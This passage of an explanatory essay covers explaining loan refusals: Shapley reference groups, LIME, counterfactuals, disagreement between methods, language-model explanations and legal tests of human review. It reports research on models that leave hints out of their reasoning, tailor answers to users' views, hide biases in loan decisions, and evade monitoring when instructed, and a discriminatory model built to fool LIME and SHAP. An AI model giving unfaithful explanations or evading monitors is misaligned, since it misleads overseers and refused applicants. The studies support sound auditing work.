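| **Points due to credit history** | **−25** | **−42.5** |

The main reason is now credit history, although the applicant, the model and the formula are the same. The applicant's debts are typical of barely approved borrowers, but the credit history is short by comparison. Because this model has only two inputs, a notice would list both, and only their order changes. If a model had fifty inputs and the notice had room for four reasons, the choice of reference could affect which reasons the applicant is told.

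The commentary accepts both comparison groups. It describes them for factors that are scored individually, as on a scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov note that it does not specifically address Shapley values for blocks of inputs.

In their own experiment, they estimated how often the choice of reference group changes the leading reason for a refusal. They simulated five populations of 300,000 credit records, set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20%, and explained 400 refusals from each population. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had barely passed, first chosen at random and then chosen because the model's trees sorted them most like the applicant. Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32% of the refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%.

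In the most pronounced case, the applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. When the applicant was compared with the randomly drawn group, which also used 53% on average, the overdue account was the main reason and revolving credit counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Revolving credit became the main reason when the comparison was with the similar group, who had all missed payments too but used only 27% of their limits.

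Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. A notice has to explain why the lender refused rather than approved, and one of the commentary's methods uses applicants around the passing score. Such a reference also shows people where they fell short of qualifying. This is a good argument against the 75th-percentile profile in Nair and colleagues' illustration, since few applicants need a profile that strong to be approved. But it doesn't settle which reference to use, because both reference groups in the simulation were close to the line and still led to different reasons for a third of applicants.

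The right reference also depends on what the user wants to find out. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) sets a candidate's protected characteristics to those of the group with the higher success rate, rather than to the average, to see whether the system would have treated a member of that group differently.

Dividing joint effects equally can also hide a useful reason. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent applications 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 units equally between history and card use, so a notice limited to two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. If the card use figure was a reporting error, correcting it alone would remove all 4 units, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to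 check it.

Ranking factors by how much the score would change if each were corrected alone isn't a safe replacement. Shanklin and colleagues also describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would identify neither as a reason.

Even a correct reason may mislead the applicant about whether a value was too high or too low. The simulated applicant with the overdue account had a credit history of more than 24 years. Compared with the random group, this *raised* the estimated risk, because the simulation deliberately made short histories less risky for people with high card use. A notice could accurately list "length of credit history", and the commentary would not require the lender to add that the history was too long.

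### Explanations from nearby applicants

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, produces reasons. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant. This formula is called a local surrogate because it stands in for the complex model near that one applicant, and its coefficients serve as the reasons.

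LIME fits a linear formula *g* by keeping both its error and the number of inputs it uses small. The error is the squared difference between *g* and the real model, summed over the altered copies, with more weight on copies closer to the applicant. One version of SHAP solves the same kind of problem with weights from game theory.

LIME's user decides what counts as close and how many copies to make. For lending specifically, Nair and colleagues object that a straight line that fits well around a score of 520 may fit badly at 580, where the lender would have approved the loan. LIME then can't explain the gap between the two scores.

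People can also make ordinary mistakes when using the software. While working on *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the researchers found that the most obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed every explanation, so that factors in a person's favour appeared to count against them. They now test for this error automatically on a model whose behaviour they know. A lender that skipped such a test could send out thousands of letters with the same error.

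A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, without using shares or coefficients. In our case, the table shows that with average debts and their own credit history, the applicant would have scored 590 and the lender would have approved the loan. With an average history and their existing debts, they would have scored 560 and still been refused. Since 590 is above the threshold, a slightly smaller change in debts would probably have been enough.

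This explanation and the comparison with barely approved applicants, which made credit history the main reason, are both accurate. But if our applicant had the credit history of a barely approved borrower and kept the same debts, the score would rise only to 570. Someone who read "length of credit history" at the top of the letter might wait years and be refused again, when paying the debts down to the average would have been enough.

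Counterfactuals also have problems, mainly that there are so many of them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, generated them for German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 characteristics each. With a common type of complex model, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for every person. Which one is the "smallest" change depends on how the lender compares changes in different characteristics, for instance how many euros of debt count as much as one year of credit history. Nair and colleagues suggest restricting the search to things the applicant can realistically change, which at least rules out impossible changes such as having opened an account ten years ago.

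The advice may also become outdated. Bordt and colleagues took counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model and tested them on a logistic regression that had reached the same decision, and fewer than half still worked. A lender that replaces its model while the applicant is paying off debts may therefore refuse someone who did exactly what the letter suggested.

### How far the methods disagree

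For the standard study of disagreement between explanation methods, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the denial in another.

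They then ran six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models for four datasets. Two of these, German Credit and COMPAS, were tables of facts about people. COMPAS covers criminal defendants and has seven characteristics per person. For a neural network on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods produced opposed rankings for multiple defendants, with characteristics near the top of one ranking tending to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, possibly because it has more characteristics to rank. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

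Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Four of the six measure how sensitive the score is to tiny changes, or build on that, while SHAP compares the person with a reference, such as the average. Both kinds of method can be right and still give different answers, but the lender has to put one list of reasons in the letter.

Newer work on credit data suggests that the reasons are steadier once the lender has fixed the method and the comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov refitted their model with two other boosted-tree programs, keeping the same applicants and comparison group, and the leading reason stayed the same for 94 to 97% of applicants. The test conditions favoured agreement because the data were simulated and clean, there were only six blocks of inputs, and the three programs were similar.

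*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP's rankings of variables across different models, using real data on credit card defaults in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest variables ranked consistently, while the ranks of those in the middle varied considerably. If the reasons in individual notices follow the same pattern, the first reason is fairly dependable and the third and fourth are much less so.

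One response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to add agreement between explanation methods to a model's training goals, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to tolerate. This could leave a lender with fewer conflicting explanations to account for, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of which explanation is most faithful can also disagree, so testing alone may not tell a lender which one to use. One test checks whether the score changes a lot when you remove the factors named in the explanation. Another checks whether those factors are enough to produce the score by themselves. A third checks whether the stated contributions predict the score's changes. For any two of these tests, the researchers constructed cases in which the two ranked different explanations of the same output highest.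 They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that whoever applies it has to say what the explanation claims and justify that choice by how the explanation will be used. So when the CFPB told lenders in 2022 to validate their post hoc explanations, it left them to decide what counts as valid.

### When the lender has something to hide

Slack and colleagues examined how a dishonest lender could disguise a discriminatory model. Using the German Credit dataset, they built a model that based its decisions about real applicants on gender alone. LIME and SHAP both analyse a model by feeding it artificial applicants, which tend to look different from real ones. The researchers used this difference to make their model discriminate against real applicants but not artificial ones.

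With LIME, the top-ranked reason shifted from gender to loan payments relative to income for 91% of the people in the test, and with SHAP it shifted for 85%. The model disguised for SHAP matched the original's decisions only 80% of the time, and the test was small, with about 100 people. Still, anyone who relied on the explanations alone would have cleared a model that used only gender.

The same weakness could in principle affect an honest lender, whose model may behave oddly on artificial applicants because it wasn't fitted to them. Sudjianto and Burakov checked this in their simulation and found that the model's error on artificial mixtures of refused and approved applicants was about the same as on the refused applicants themselves. This is reassuring about well-fitted models with sensibly grouped inputs, but it offers no protection against deliberate deception.

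Bordt and colleagues argue that a lender can pick the explanation that suits it without disguising its model. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, in which the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. A refused loan is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender. The lender chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and several choices are defensible for each. Bordt and colleagues say a complex model has no single true reason for its decision against which to check the explanation, so an outsider can't prove that the lender's choice was improper.

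Our table shows how little effort this would take. A lender worried that "length of credit history" will prompt complaints from young people can use the average applicant as its reference, list debts first and cite the official commentary in its defence.

Bordt and colleagues also say that explanations are redundant even for an inspector, because an inspector who can run cases through the model to check them would learn more by testing it for discrimination directly. This is convincing for inspectors but less so for applicants, who can't run anything through the model and for whom a reason may be the only clue that their file contains a mistake. The lender would also have less freedom if a regulator fixed the method and the reference group in advance, which the American commentary deliberately avoids doing.

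### Whether the complex model is worth it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining complex ones. As Slack and colleagues summarize her argument, post hoc explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model, and they present correlations instead of information about the original computation. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) uses the same argument to conclude that models readable by design are often preferable for high-stakes decisions on tabular data, which would include most loan applications.

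The objection is strongest against LIME, which replaces the model with an approximation. Baseline Shapley values use the model's actual scores, so they contain no approximation error for a given reference. But they combine each factor's own effect with its share of any interaction. Unlike a readable model, "Debts −55, history −25" doesn't show that 30 of those points were lost only because the two factors occurred together.

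The usual reply is that complex models predict better, and that a lender with worse predictions refuses more people who would have repaid. Some financial supervisors are willing to accept the trade-off. The difference in accuracy varies between studies but is small in recent ones.

Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random bad case as riskier than a random good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a complex model scored 0.917 and a readable additive model scored 0.900. The paper treats this gap as a real loss of accuracy in exchange for readability, and finds that post hoc explanations of the complex model lose little of what the additive model would have shown.

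*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found practically no gap between a readable model and CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program. The readable model was an explainable boosting machine, which builds the curves of an additive model out of many small trees. It scored 0.8430 against CatBoost's 0.8439, a difference well within the margin the researchers had set in advance for calling two models equivalent. The data were about heart disease, so the result is only suggestive for lending.

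Results for readable neural networks fall in between. *XNNTab* (2025) presents one that performed as well as the boosted-tree program XGBoost on two datasets and slightly worse on three. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities. The study found no predictable ranking of methods for classification tasks, such as predicting whether someone will default.

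Whether a gap of 0.017 matters depends on the loan book. It could be worth a lot of money to a large lender, but a small one might gain less from it than it spends on validating the explanations. Because the answer differs so much between datasets, a lender that claims to need a complex model should be able to show the gap on its own past loans.

As a middle course, Nair and colleagues describe models that add curves for single inputs to surfaces for pairs of inputs, and exclude interactions among three or more inputs. With 20 inputs, exact Shapley values then take at most 760 evaluations of these small pieces, instead of a million scores from the full model. The paper also discusses requiring the model to be monotonic, so that, for example, a longer credit history can never lower the score and no applicant can be refused for having too long a history.

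The lender still has to choose a reference. Suppose our applicant gets 90 points for debts and 60 for credit history on an ordinary scorecard. If all applicants average 130 and 85, the applicant is 40 points short on debts and 25 short on history. If barely approved applicants average 110 and 100, the shortfalls are 20 and 40. The main reason changes from debts to credit history, even though anyone can read the scorecard and check the subtraction.

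## When a language model explains its own answer

The methods so far need a fixed list of inputs and a score to divide among them. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take in whole documents and answer in prose, with reasons included. Suppose our lender gives one the applicant's form, bank statements and covering letter, and asks for a recommendation. The model returns:

> Refuse. Debt payments already take up a large share of the applicant's income, which leaves little room for another loan.

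The lender could almost paste this into the refusal letter, but it is a different kind of evidence from a Shapley value. The figure "debts −55" came from the scoring model's outputs. The language model wrote the sentence about debts without any such measurement, by predicting likely next words, as it does for all its text. Explanations of refused loans often mention debts, so the sentence would sound plausible whether or not it was true.

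The problem is smaller if the lender uses a language model only to phrase reasons that another method has computed, because an employee can check the letter against the figures.

### Reasons before and after the answer

If the lender gets the word "refuse" and then asks why, the model generates a rationale to fit that recommendation. The rationale can't have influenced the recommendation because the model wrote it afterwards.

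Many current models also write reasoning text, or a "chain of thought", before they answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so this text can influence the answer. If the model writes that debt payments of $1,080 are 45% of a monthly income of $2,400, it can use that percentage in its recommendation.

Reasoning text is still an incomplete record. The model can draw on the whole file when it produces the recommendation, and much of the calculation behind each word never appears as text. A remark in the covering letter could therefore change the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

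### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test such explanations by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and found that hints systematically changed models' answers but the explanations left them out.

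Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long reasoning text before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lender can't assume that a detailed explanation is accurate.

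Young then ran the six hints on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% when the hint was the user's own opinion. A loan officer who types "I'm inclined to refuse this one, do you agree?" gives the same kind of hint, and may get an explanation that cites debt ratios without mentioning the officer's opinion.

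The final answer, which is the part most users read, reveals less than the reasoning text. In a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of the cases where models followed misleading hints, the reasoning text mentioned the hint and the answer did not. A lender that saves only the answer therefore keeps the less informative text. Some suppliers show their customers only a summary of the reasoning.

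In these tests, the hint is part of the question. In a working system, the model often fetches information through software tools, and that information might include an applicant's emails or a colleague's note on the file. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The questions called for a judgement, for instance on a county board's vote about resettling refugees. Each model also received a clue to the user's views, either in the user's message or in a document that a tool returned.

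Gema and colleagues took the answers that matched the user's views and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, the reasoning stated this less often when the clue came through a tool. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The rate was also lower for every model when the clue was raw material, such as a browsing history, instead of a plain statement of the user's views. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably raise the rate.

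All these percentages depend on how the marking is done. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, disputes that faithfulness is an objective property of a model. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When Gema and colleagues had a second AI model mark their transcripts, every model's rate was higher, though the main patterns held. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer to rely on than any single figure.

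### When reasoning text is informative

Failure to mention a hint may also be weaker evidence than it seems that a reasoning text is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that many of the same texts, more than half for some models, pass other tests of faithfulness. When the models were allowed to write more, they mentioned the hint more often, in as many as 90% of texts in some settings. The paper also shows that a hint can change the answer through the reasoning text even when the text never mentions it.

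That is encouraging for an engineer who wants to know whether the reasoning affects the answer. It helps our lender much less, because Regulation B requires the lender to name the factor, and the text leaves it out.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation group METR asked whether reasoning text contains enough information for developers to monitor their models, even if it is incomplete. Its experiments suggested that it might. Other researchers argue that on tasks that are complex enough, a model can't reach its answer without writing out the steps.

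If that is right, a lender can trust some parts of the text more than others. A model that has to add up twelve months of bank statements will probably write out the sums, so a reviewer can catch a misread salary. A bias against a name or a writing style can affect the answer without any intermediate steps, so the text is least likely to show that kind of influence.

The newest models may be harder to monitor this way. OpenAI has built 13 evaluations to measure how much reasoning text reveals. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, which a lender wouldn't do. Still, OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for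 Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

### Changing one fact and running the case again

A lender doesn't have to rely on the model's own account. It can change one fact in the file, run the case again and see whether the recommendation changes. Language models can give different answers to the same file, so suppose our lender runs each version 20 times:

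| Version of the applicant's file | Refusals out of 20 |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 18 |
| Debts lowered to the average | 17 |
| Oldest account three years old instead of 14 months | 5 |

The model's explanation cited high debts, but lowering them made almost no difference, while a longer credit history turned most of the refusals into approvals. "Your debts are too high" would therefore be a false reason. As with the scoring model, changing one fact at a time can miss effects that appear only when two facts change together, so the lender should also test some pairs of changes.

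Matched pairs can also uncover influences that no explanation mentions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search. One language model reads a few sample files and suggests features that might sway a decision. Software then writes two versions of each file, one with the feature and one without, and the model under test makes a decision on each.

For example, our lender could rewrite the covering letters in 1,000 old files, once formally and once chattily, without changing any facts:

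| | Chatty version approved | Chatty version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal version approved** | 610 | 50 |
| **Formal version refused** | 20 | 320 |

The formal versions got 660 approvals and the chatty ones 630, a difference of three percentage points. The evidence comes from the 70 files where the two versions had different outcomes. If tone had no effect, random variation would flip about as many files in one direction as in the other, roughly 35 each way. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired yes-or-no results, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

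(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) ≈ 12.9

A value that high would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The lender then reads the explanations for those 70 files. If only seven of them (10%) give tone as a reason, tone is influencing decisions but usually goes unmentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues set the limit for the share of explanations that mention the factor at 30%.

They ran their version on 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven models, most of them from 2025. Five models favoured women by around two percentage points, usually without mentioning gender. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved formally written applications 4.4 points more often than informal ones. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where it had changed the decision. Two applications had the same debt-to-income ratio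 and differed only in a single sentence about religion. The model's reasoning treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

A human reviewer reading either explanation alone would have had no reason to object. Training a model to reason doesn't seem to solve this, since a reasoning model and its counterpart without that training had the same number of unmentioned biases on the loan task.

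To check the method, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favour certain features. The method caught 34 of the 40 planted biases and got the direction right every time. But it can only find features that a person or model has suggested testing. Rewriting one feature can also accidentally change another, and the researchers' quality check rejected 42% of the candidate features for reasons like this.

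Their definition of a mention is also generous, because it includes explanations that dismiss a feature as "not a factor", so a model would pass even if its explanations wrongly denied that religion had influenced its decisions. A lender should therefore look first at the difference in approvals, whatever the explanations contain. Some differences are legitimate, because a feature that the explanation leaves out can be a sensible lending criterion.

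### Citations and fixed rules

The lender can also require the model to cite its evidence, down to the page of the bank statement, and have software check that the cited passage exists. A reviewer can then open the statement and see whether the $1,080 is there. This catches invented and misread facts, which are probably the errors an applicant would most want caught. But an accurate citation doesn't show that the fact influenced the recommendation. The model could cite the debts correctly even if the covering letter had tipped the decision. In the terms of the ISO/IEC draft, the citation supports a justification but doesn't establish the rationale.

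A more thorough solution is to have ordinary software make the decision instead of the language model. The model extracts the income and debt payments from the documents, and the software applies the lender's rule, such as refusing anyone whose payments exceed 40% of income. Our applicant's payments are 45% of income, so the software refuses the application, and "debt payments above 40% of income" is the actual reason. The lender then only needs to check that the model extracted the figures correctly.

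Young describes a similar method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a program and the program works out the answer. The program's steps are a faithful account of how it reached the answer. Young adds that the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into a program.

That limits its use in lending as well. A lender that uses a language model presumably wants it to weigh things no rule covers, such as a letter explaining that the applicant missed payments while in hospital. The lender could let the model decide and apply rules only afterwards, for instance to block any loan above a certain amount. But the rules would explain only the decisions on applications they block, and the lender would still not know why the model approved or rejected the others.

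### Looking inside the model

Some researchers try to trace the computation itself. They record the network's activity while it processes a file, look for a pattern that corresponds to a concept, such as the applicant's sex, and suppress that pattern to see whether the recommendation changes. This is a matched-pair test that changes the model's internal activity instead of the file. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks, who used such methods to confirm that internal representations of demographic traits cause biases like those Arcuschin's team found. Two quantitative analysts at Barclays, Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat, have also presented a method for monitoring AI this way.

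A lender that rents a model over the internet can't see inside it, which is the first obstacle to using these methods. The methods also work best for checking a specific suspicion, and they don't yet produce a reliable ranked list of reasons for refusing a particular loan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in 2025 that a true "MRI for AI" was about five years away.

### Fixing failures without interpreting the model

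Michael Hsu, who supervised US national banks as Acting Comptroller of the Currency from 2021 to 2025, thinks regulators shouldn't wait for language models to become explainable. His *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* compares a conventional risk model to a mechanical watch that staff can take apart to find the broken piece. Nobody can do that with a language model. But Hsu argues that the purpose of taking a model apart was always to fix it, so regulators should ask whether a bank can see enough of what its system does to correct it after a failure. Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* calls this approach "decision-focused". Hsu was writing about US guidance on model risk, which has since excluded generative AI.

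Besides reasoning text, Hsu recommends tracing what AI agents do at each step and breaking a task into a fixed series of prompts. The main example is an investigation into possible money laundering, for which compliance staff write ten prompts in advance. Separate prompts tell the model to summarise the transaction, mark each warning sign as true or false, list missing customer information, draft a report and recommend whether to file it. If the recommendation is wrong, a reviewer can look for the faulty step and rewrite its prompt.

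This would work quite well for parts of our loan example. If the applicant complains about a wrong income figure, the lender can check the step that extracted it. The lender can also control what each step receives. If the final step never gets the covering letter, the letter's tone can't directly affect the recommendation, which is a better safeguard than asking the model to ignore the tone.

Hsu concedes that reasoning text can be unfaithful, that agent traces can be incomplete, and that chains of prompts are brittle at scale and vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the documents. In Hsu's example, the fourth prompt also tells the model to produce a risk score and list the "top 5 drivers with weight percentages". Those percentages would look like Shapley values, but the model would generate them as text, without anyone calculating them from its behaviour. Another prompt asks for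 counterfactual analysis in some cases, though according to Arcuschin and colleagues, Mayne and colleagues found that language models can't reliably produce minimal counterfactuals about themselves. A bank could replace the percentages and the counterfactual analysis with matched-pair tests and keep the rest of the chain.

Other objections concern the general approach. Seonkyu Jeong, writing for GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, accepts that controls around a finished model are necessary but considers them fragile, and wants developers to build explainability into the model's structure. That is good advice for a lender building its own scoring model, but a lender that rents a language model can't redesign it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that can't be understood. But they also summarise guidance for insurers that is close to Hsu's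 position, recommending extra controls and human oversight when a very complex system can't be explained well enough.

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman criticises similar calls among AI researchers for more practical explanations and argues that they won't settle what works until someone formally defines the "concrete task". For our lender, "actionable" could mean that an engineer can fix a prompt, that the reviewer overturns more wrong refusals, or that the applicant can get a loan next time. An explanation could do well at one of these and badly at another, so the lender would have to choose one and measure whether the explanation improves it.

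More basically, a bank has to notice a failure before it can fix it. A lender finds out that it approved a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, the refusal looks like any other unless the applicant complains. Matched-pair tests help because they don't depend on anyone noticing a bad outcome first.

Hsu's proposal is mainly about managing a bank's risks, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But our applicant has already been refused and wants to know why. US law requires the lender to give the reason, and a better prompt for the next applicant won't provide it.

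## What makes human involvement count

A member of staff confirmed the decision to refuse our applicant, and several of the rights described above depend on whether that confirmation counts as human involvement. This gives a lender a motive to include a person in the process even if that person does nothing useful. European and American rule-makers have written tests for distinguishing a real review from a mere signature, and courts have begun to apply them.

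### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

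The EU's data protection authorities, in guidelines they revised in 2018, rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let any lender avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm". Under the guidelines, an employee who routinely applies automatic profiles without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement. The oversight has to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

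The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) was harder because the human worked for a different company from the one that produced the score. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

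The Court of Justice rejected this argument and treated the score itself as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Under a narrower reading, the applicant could have asked the bank for the logic behind the score, which the bank didn't have, while the agency that did have it would have owed no explanation. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

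The Court set no figure for "strongly". If our lender had bought the score of 520 from an agency, and its reviewers had approved only three of the last 1,000 applicants who scored below 580, the case would look very much like SCHUFA. It would not if they had approved 150. But the approval rate is only indirect evidence of how reviewers reach their decisions. Reviewers who approve three in 1,000 may be ignoring the files, or they may be reading every page and finding that the score is nearly always right.

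Our lender probably wouldn't gain much by objecting that SCHUFA was about a score that one company passed to another, since it would be odd if a lender could weaken its customers' rights by moving the model in-house.

### Two signatures at Uber

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on what a firm has to prove about its reviewers. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Its software flagged suspicious activity, and Uber said specialists in its risk team then investigated, two of whom had to agree before it closed an account permanently. A lower court had accepted this as human decision-making in 2021.

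The appeal court found that the human intervention was not much more than a purely symbolic act, and noted that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. Requiring a second person to agree adds nothing if neither person examines the evidence. The ruling also matters because the court held the lack of evidence against Uber. The drivers couldn't know what had happened inside the risk team, and Uber, which could, failed to show it.

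On the same day, the court ruled against another ride-hailing company, Ola, which automatically calculated fraud probability scores and earnings profiles and used them in allocating work. The court treated these as automated decisions too. They are much less visible than a closed account, since a driver who gets worse rides may never learn that a profile was the cause. A firm could have someone carefully review dismissals but nobody review the decisions that determine what drivers earn.

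### The British and Californian definitions

The new Article 22A sets out the UK's test of meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A credit score is a form of profiling, so the more our lender relies on the score of 520, the harder it is to call the reviewer's involvement meaningful. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

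Under the ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, which it wrote for the old Article 22, reviewers must actively check a recommendation and not routinely apply it. They need real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the system. They must also interpret the recommendation and weigh it alongside all available input data and other relevant factors.

California's definition is the easiest to use as a checklist. Its rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement, the decision-maker must:

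- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A reviewer who sees only "520, refuse" fails the second requirement, even with years of experience and full authority to approve the loan.

The definitions are similar, but firms in California and Britain face different incentives. A Californian business is exempt from the rules on automated decisions if its reviewers pass the test, so it has good reason to claim that they do. A British lender gains less from that claim because it can now automate most decisions as long as it offers the safeguards. It might find it cheaper to admit that its decisions are automated and have its reviewers focus on people who object.

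### Understand, disregard, override, stop

The EU's AI Act approaches the matter from the design of the system. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that people can effectively oversee it. The provider must either build the necessary measures into the system or identify them for the deployer to carry out. In proportion to the circumstances, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

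- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26(2) then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. For credit scoring, both articles are among the rules postponed until December 2027.

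Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. A lender could give a trained employee all these powers, let the model refuse applicants by itself and still comply with Article 14, but the refusals would be solely automated under the GDPR. Complying with the GDPR doesn't guarantee compliance with the AI Act either, because a reviewer might study each file carefully but have no way to notice that the model had begun to misread incomes across the whole portfolio.

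The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for uses such as law enforcement. Uber's procedure did not require separate confirmation.

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities. Some worried that using a kill switch on one system might hold up payments across the financial system. The consequences for our lender would be smaller, but applications would keep arriving after someone stopped the model, and an American lender would still have 30 days to answer each completed one. Our lender therefore needs a manual queue and staff who still know how to assess a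 loan without a score.

### What the tests have in common

The tests reduce to five conditions, though the core of each test covers only some of them.

| Condition | EU guidelines on Article 22 | ICO guidance | California | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All relevant data | All available inputs and other relevant factors | The output and any other relevant information | The system's abilities, limits and output |
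| Competence | To change the decision | To go against the recommendation | To interpret and use the output | Competence and training |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Necessary support", at most |
| Authority | To change the decision | To go against the recommendation | To make or change the decision | To disregard, override, reverse or stop |
| Independence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Awareness of automation bias, at most |

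Time is the easiest condition to check and probably the one firms are most tempted to cut. A reviewer with 200 files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That is enough to read a score and a summary but not twelve months of bank statements, so the reviewer can't "consider all the relevant data", even if the job description requires it. In practice, if reviewers are required to analyse the file, firms have to give them enough time to do so.

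Independence covers the pressures on the reviewer. If approving someone below 580 takes a written justification and a manager's signature, while refusing takes one click, the reviewer formally has full authority but also a strong reason not to use it. Targets for files per hour have the same effect.

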